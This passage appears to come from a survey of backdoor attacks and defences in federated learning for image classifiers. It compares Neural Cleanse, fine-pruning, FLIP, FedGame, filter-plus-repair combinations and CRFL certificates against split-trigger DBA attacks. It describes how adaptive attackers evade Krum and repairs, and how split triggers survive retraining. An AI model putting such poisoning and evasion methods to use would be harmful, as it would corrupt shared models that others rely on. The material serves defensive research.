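Neural Cleanse looks for one small pattern per class, but a model can have several triggers for the same class. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting nine white squares in different parts of traffic-sign images, each with an attack success rate above 90%. One round of searching and retraining removed only one of them. Three rounds brought the success rates of all nine below 5%.

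The outcome is harder to predict for a split trigger, because many of its pieces work only partly. Suppose each of four bars succeeds 70% of the time alone and all four together succeed 90% of the time. No combination of the bars meets the 99% requirement, so the search has to find a pattern stronger than the attackers' trigger. It could thicken the bars or add other pixels that push the model towards the target class. Retraining would then weaken the bars only to the extent that the model treats them like the recovered pattern. If one bar worked 99% of the time, the size penalty would favour that bar alone, and the defender might need several rounds, as with the nine squares.

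A recovered trigger can work very well without matching the attacker's. In one face-recognition model, Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. This cut the recovered trigger's ASR to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. Retraining the same model worked much better.

### Repairing split-trained models

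Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, had earlier proposed a repair that doesn't require finding the trigger. The defender prunes neurons that are little used on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. The method combines the two steps because neither was enough by itself.

Lian and colleagues tested fine-pruning, fine-tuning alone and Neural Cleanse on 30 CIFAR-10 models. Each model had been through 200 rounds of training, with four attackers sampled like other clients. For half of the models, the attackers trained on the full trigger, and for the other half, each attacker trained on one piece of it. The server had 100 clean images for the repair.

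Fine-pruning and fine-tuning left the backdoors in place. With compact pieces on ResNet-18, for example, fine-pruning only lowered the ASR from 86.4% to 85.9%. On VGG-11 the ASR rose slightly. Both methods also lowered clean accuracy by about five points, probably because 100 images are too few to retrain a network well.

Neural Cleanse had a much larger effect. The table shows average success rates in percent.

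| Network and layout | Attackers trained on | Full trigger before | Full trigger after | Best single piece after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, compact | Full trigger | 87.0 | 20.9 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18, compact | Pieces | 86.4 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-18, corners | Full trigger | 85.7 | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-18, corners | Pieces | 92.7 | 58.4 | 11.2 |
| VGG-11, compact | Full trigger | 81.1 | 27.7 | 5.0 |
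| VGG-11, compact | Pieces | 75.4 | 19.0 | 23.3 |

The repair lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Fine-tuning alone lowered it by about five, so the drop might be smaller if the server had more clean images.

Single pieces of a trigger often work by themselves in split-trained models, so a repair might disable the full trigger but leave a piece active. Lian and colleagues looked for models in which the full trigger had fallen below 20% while a piece still reached 50%, and found none. On VGG-11, however, the most effective piece still reached 23.3% after the repair, compared with 19.0% for the full trigger, so testing only the full trigger would have slightly underestimated what remained of the backdoor.

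The corner layout had the opposite problem. After the repair, the best single piece worked only 11.2% of the time, but all four together still worked 58.4%. Testing the pieces one at a time would have made this repair look successful. Retraining may have weakened each piece's effect without eliminating it, so that triggering the backdoor now took several pieces at once.

When the pieces were in the corners, the split backdoor survived better than the full-trigger backdoor in all five repetitions, by 13.0 to 47.7 points, although it had started only about 7 points ahead. With a compact layout, it survived less well on average. Lian and colleagues don't know why the corners help. The size penalty can't explain it directly, since the penalty counts changed pixels and ignores the distance between them. The search itself succeeded, because the recovered pattern reached the target 99% of the time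 on all 30 models, so the failure seems to come from a mismatch between that pattern and the attackers' trigger.

Neural Cleanse did worse here than in its original tests, where the defender usually had thousands of clean images. Having fewer images may not fully explain this, because Wang and colleagues report that the amount of data had little effect on their results. Lian and colleagues tried only one configuration of each repair and don't report running Neural Cleanse a second time, although a second run had removed the remaining triggers in the nine-square experiment.

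### Trigger searches during training

Other defences look for backdoors during federated training. In FLIP, clients search for possible triggers and train their models to resist them. FedGame treats the defence as a game against the attacker and adjusts the weight of each client's update. In BackdoorIndicator, the server checks clients' models with a test task built from images unlike the normal training data.

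The original evaluations of FedGame and BackdoorIndicator included DBA, under conditions that favoured the attackers. According to Lian and colleagues, six of ten clients ran DBA in the FedGame tests and 40% did in the BackdoorIndicator tests, and all of these clients joined every round. The FLIP paper did not test DBA.

Liu and colleagues later ran FLIP and FedGame against DBA in their serverless networks, with each peer applying the defence itself. These are the attack success rates in percent:

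| Mixing method | Attack | No defence | FLIP | FedGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | DBA | 65.6 | 43.1 | 58.7 |
| Swift | Full trigger | 78.2 | 69.9 | 72.8 |
| DSGD | DBA | 71.2 | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| DSGD | Full trigger | 76.4 | 68.8 | 64.7 |

FLIP reduced DBA's success more than the full trigger's with Swift but less with DSGD, so the results don't show that splitting makes a backdoor easier or harder to resist. Both defences lowered the success of the grouped version of DBA that Liu and colleagues designed for these networks by at most 4.4 points. Neither defence was made for a system without a server, and they might do better with one.

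### Combining a filter with a repair

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that filters and repairs fail against different attacks. They describe an attack by its deviation δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. A filter such as Krum catches updates with a large δ. Fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors with a small δ, because they have changed the model only a little. An attacker can adjust δ to get past either defence alone, but getting past both requires a δ small enough to pass the filter and large enough to survive the repair. The right combination of defences might leave no such value.

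The repair adapted a fine-tuning method with high learning rates. The original method often destroyed federated models, so the adapted version limited the size of each training step. The server had 2,000 clean images, 4% of CIFAR-10's training data.

The defences were tested against an attacker who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending its own. Against Krum, for instance, the attacker mixes its malicious update with the average honest update, using just enough of the average for Krum to select the mixture. One malicious client among 20 was enough to defeat Krum, norm clipping or the repair alone, and two defeated FLAME.

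With the repair added, Krum held the ASR to 26.9% and FLAME held it to 13.7%, even when eight of the 20 clients were malicious. A third filter, Multi-Metrics, which combines three measures of distance, held it to 35.5%. Fenaux and colleagues call all three combinations undefeated because they count an attack as successful only when the ASR exceeds 50%, but an operator might not accept a backdoor that works a third of the time. The defended models were 75% to 80% accurate, compared with 84.6% for the undefended model under attack, a loss that Fenaux and colleagues describe as minimal.

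DBA did badly against these combinations, with an ASR of 3.6% to 3.8% using eight malicious clients. An ordinary full-trigger attack with the same number of malicious clients reached 3.1% to 4.0%. These rates are too low to show whether splitting the trigger matters. Fenaux and colleagues class DBA as a large-deviation attack, whereas Xie and colleagues expected smaller trigger pieces to keep malicious updates closer to honest ones.

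The experiment also shows that fine-tuning can work against backdoors. It failed in Lian and colleagues' tests with 100 images and five passes, but Fenaux and colleagues had 20 times as many images, trained for 100 passes and used a filter throughout the attack. However, the filters FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics all require updates that the server can read. Norm clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation, but it failed against four adaptive attackers when paired with the same fine-tuning.

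Other recent defences still focus on clients' updates. AlignIns (2025) compares each update's direction with that of the global model, and the signs of the update's largest weights with those in other clients' updates. Its evaluation included DBA with 20% of clients malicious. Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack to evade AlignIns but did not run that attack.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, combine a search for unusual updates with a reputation score for each client. They report attack success rates of about 1.1% to 11% on two traffic-sign datasets, compared with 23% to 76% under two other defences. One of their attacks requires several triggers at once, but it is a full-trigger attack because every poisoned image contains all of them. Testing against it therefore can't replace a test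 against DBA.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Within stated limits, a certificate can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, which experiments can't do. CRFL (2021), which shares three of DBA's four authors, certifies that a prediction will stay the same as long as the malicious change to training is below a certain size. It uses clipping to limit how far the model can move, and smoothing, in which many copies of the model with random noise in their weights vote on each input.

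A simplified case shows why the vote helps. Suppose the noise added to each weight has standard deviation σ, and 90% of the noisy copies choose the same class. If an attacker shifts the weights by a total distance D, a standard result for Gaussian noise puts the share that still choose that class at no less than

Φ(1.28 − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(1.28) is 90%. At D = σ, at least 61% of the copies still agree. The class is certain to keep its majority as long as D is less than 1.28σ, whatever trigger the attacker uses.

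A certificate for federated learning must also establish how large D can be. Clipping the malicious updates isn't enough to limit D, because honest clients then train from the altered model, which changes their updates too. A guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about how training carries the malicious change forward. Lian and colleagues note that CRFL's guarantee applies only under specified conditions, and that CRFL's own tests covered coordinated model replacement but not DBA. Later studies tested CRFL against an improved version of DBA and against SSRDBA, the attack with overlapping trigger shares.

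More noise extends the guarantee but makes the model less accurate. When Lian and colleagues calibrated clipping with noise on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points at a noise level of 0.0005 and by 16.1 points at 0.005. These figures show only the noise's effect on accuracy, because they did not use voting or calculate a certificate.

As with the certificate for graphs, attackers gain no advantage here by splitting a trigger, though adding attackers can use up more of the limit on malicious change.

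### DBA as a test for defences

A claim that a defence stops DBA means little without the number of attackers, given how strongly it affects DBA's success. Eleven of the fifteen papers that Lian and colleagues audited proposed defences, and they tested these against very different versions of the attack:

| Defence | Clients running DBA | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, DeepSight, Lockdown, FreqFed | Not stated | Not stated |
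| Robust learning rate | 4 of 40 | Not stated |
| Snowball, AlignIns | 20% | Not stated |
| FedREDefense | 28 of 100 | Every round |
| FLShield | 40% | Not stated |
| BackdoorIndicator | 40% | Every round |
| FedGame | 6 of 10 | Every round |

The stated shares range from 10% to 60%, so two defences that both "stop DBA" may have faced attacks of very different strength. None of the papers measured single trigger pieces, so a defence could also have passed its test while leaving a working piece in the model, although the repair experiment found no such case.

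In response, Lian and colleagues propose that studies of backdoors planted by several clients report at least the following:

- the number of attackers and how many actually take part in each round
- the attack budget, and which parts of it are equal across the attacks being compared
- a full-trigger attack with the same attackers and the same layout
- the position of the pieces and how long the attackers train locally
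- the success rates of single pieces and smaller combinations
- the success rate after a period of honest training
- clean accuracy at every point where they report attack success
- the share of malicious updates that the defence accepts
- whether any piece still works after the defence.

They also ask for comparisons with strong single-client attacks, and for results from each repetition, because split triggers often either work well or fail almost completely. Most of these items require little computing. With four pieces, testing every combination means evaluating a finished model 15 times, which takes far less computing than training it. The full-trigger comparison takes more because it requires separate training runs.

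The checklist should also include the scaling factor, because papers that test DBA rarely report it. The attack budget counts malicious updates and their weight in the server's average, but an attacker can multiply an update by 100 without changing either number.
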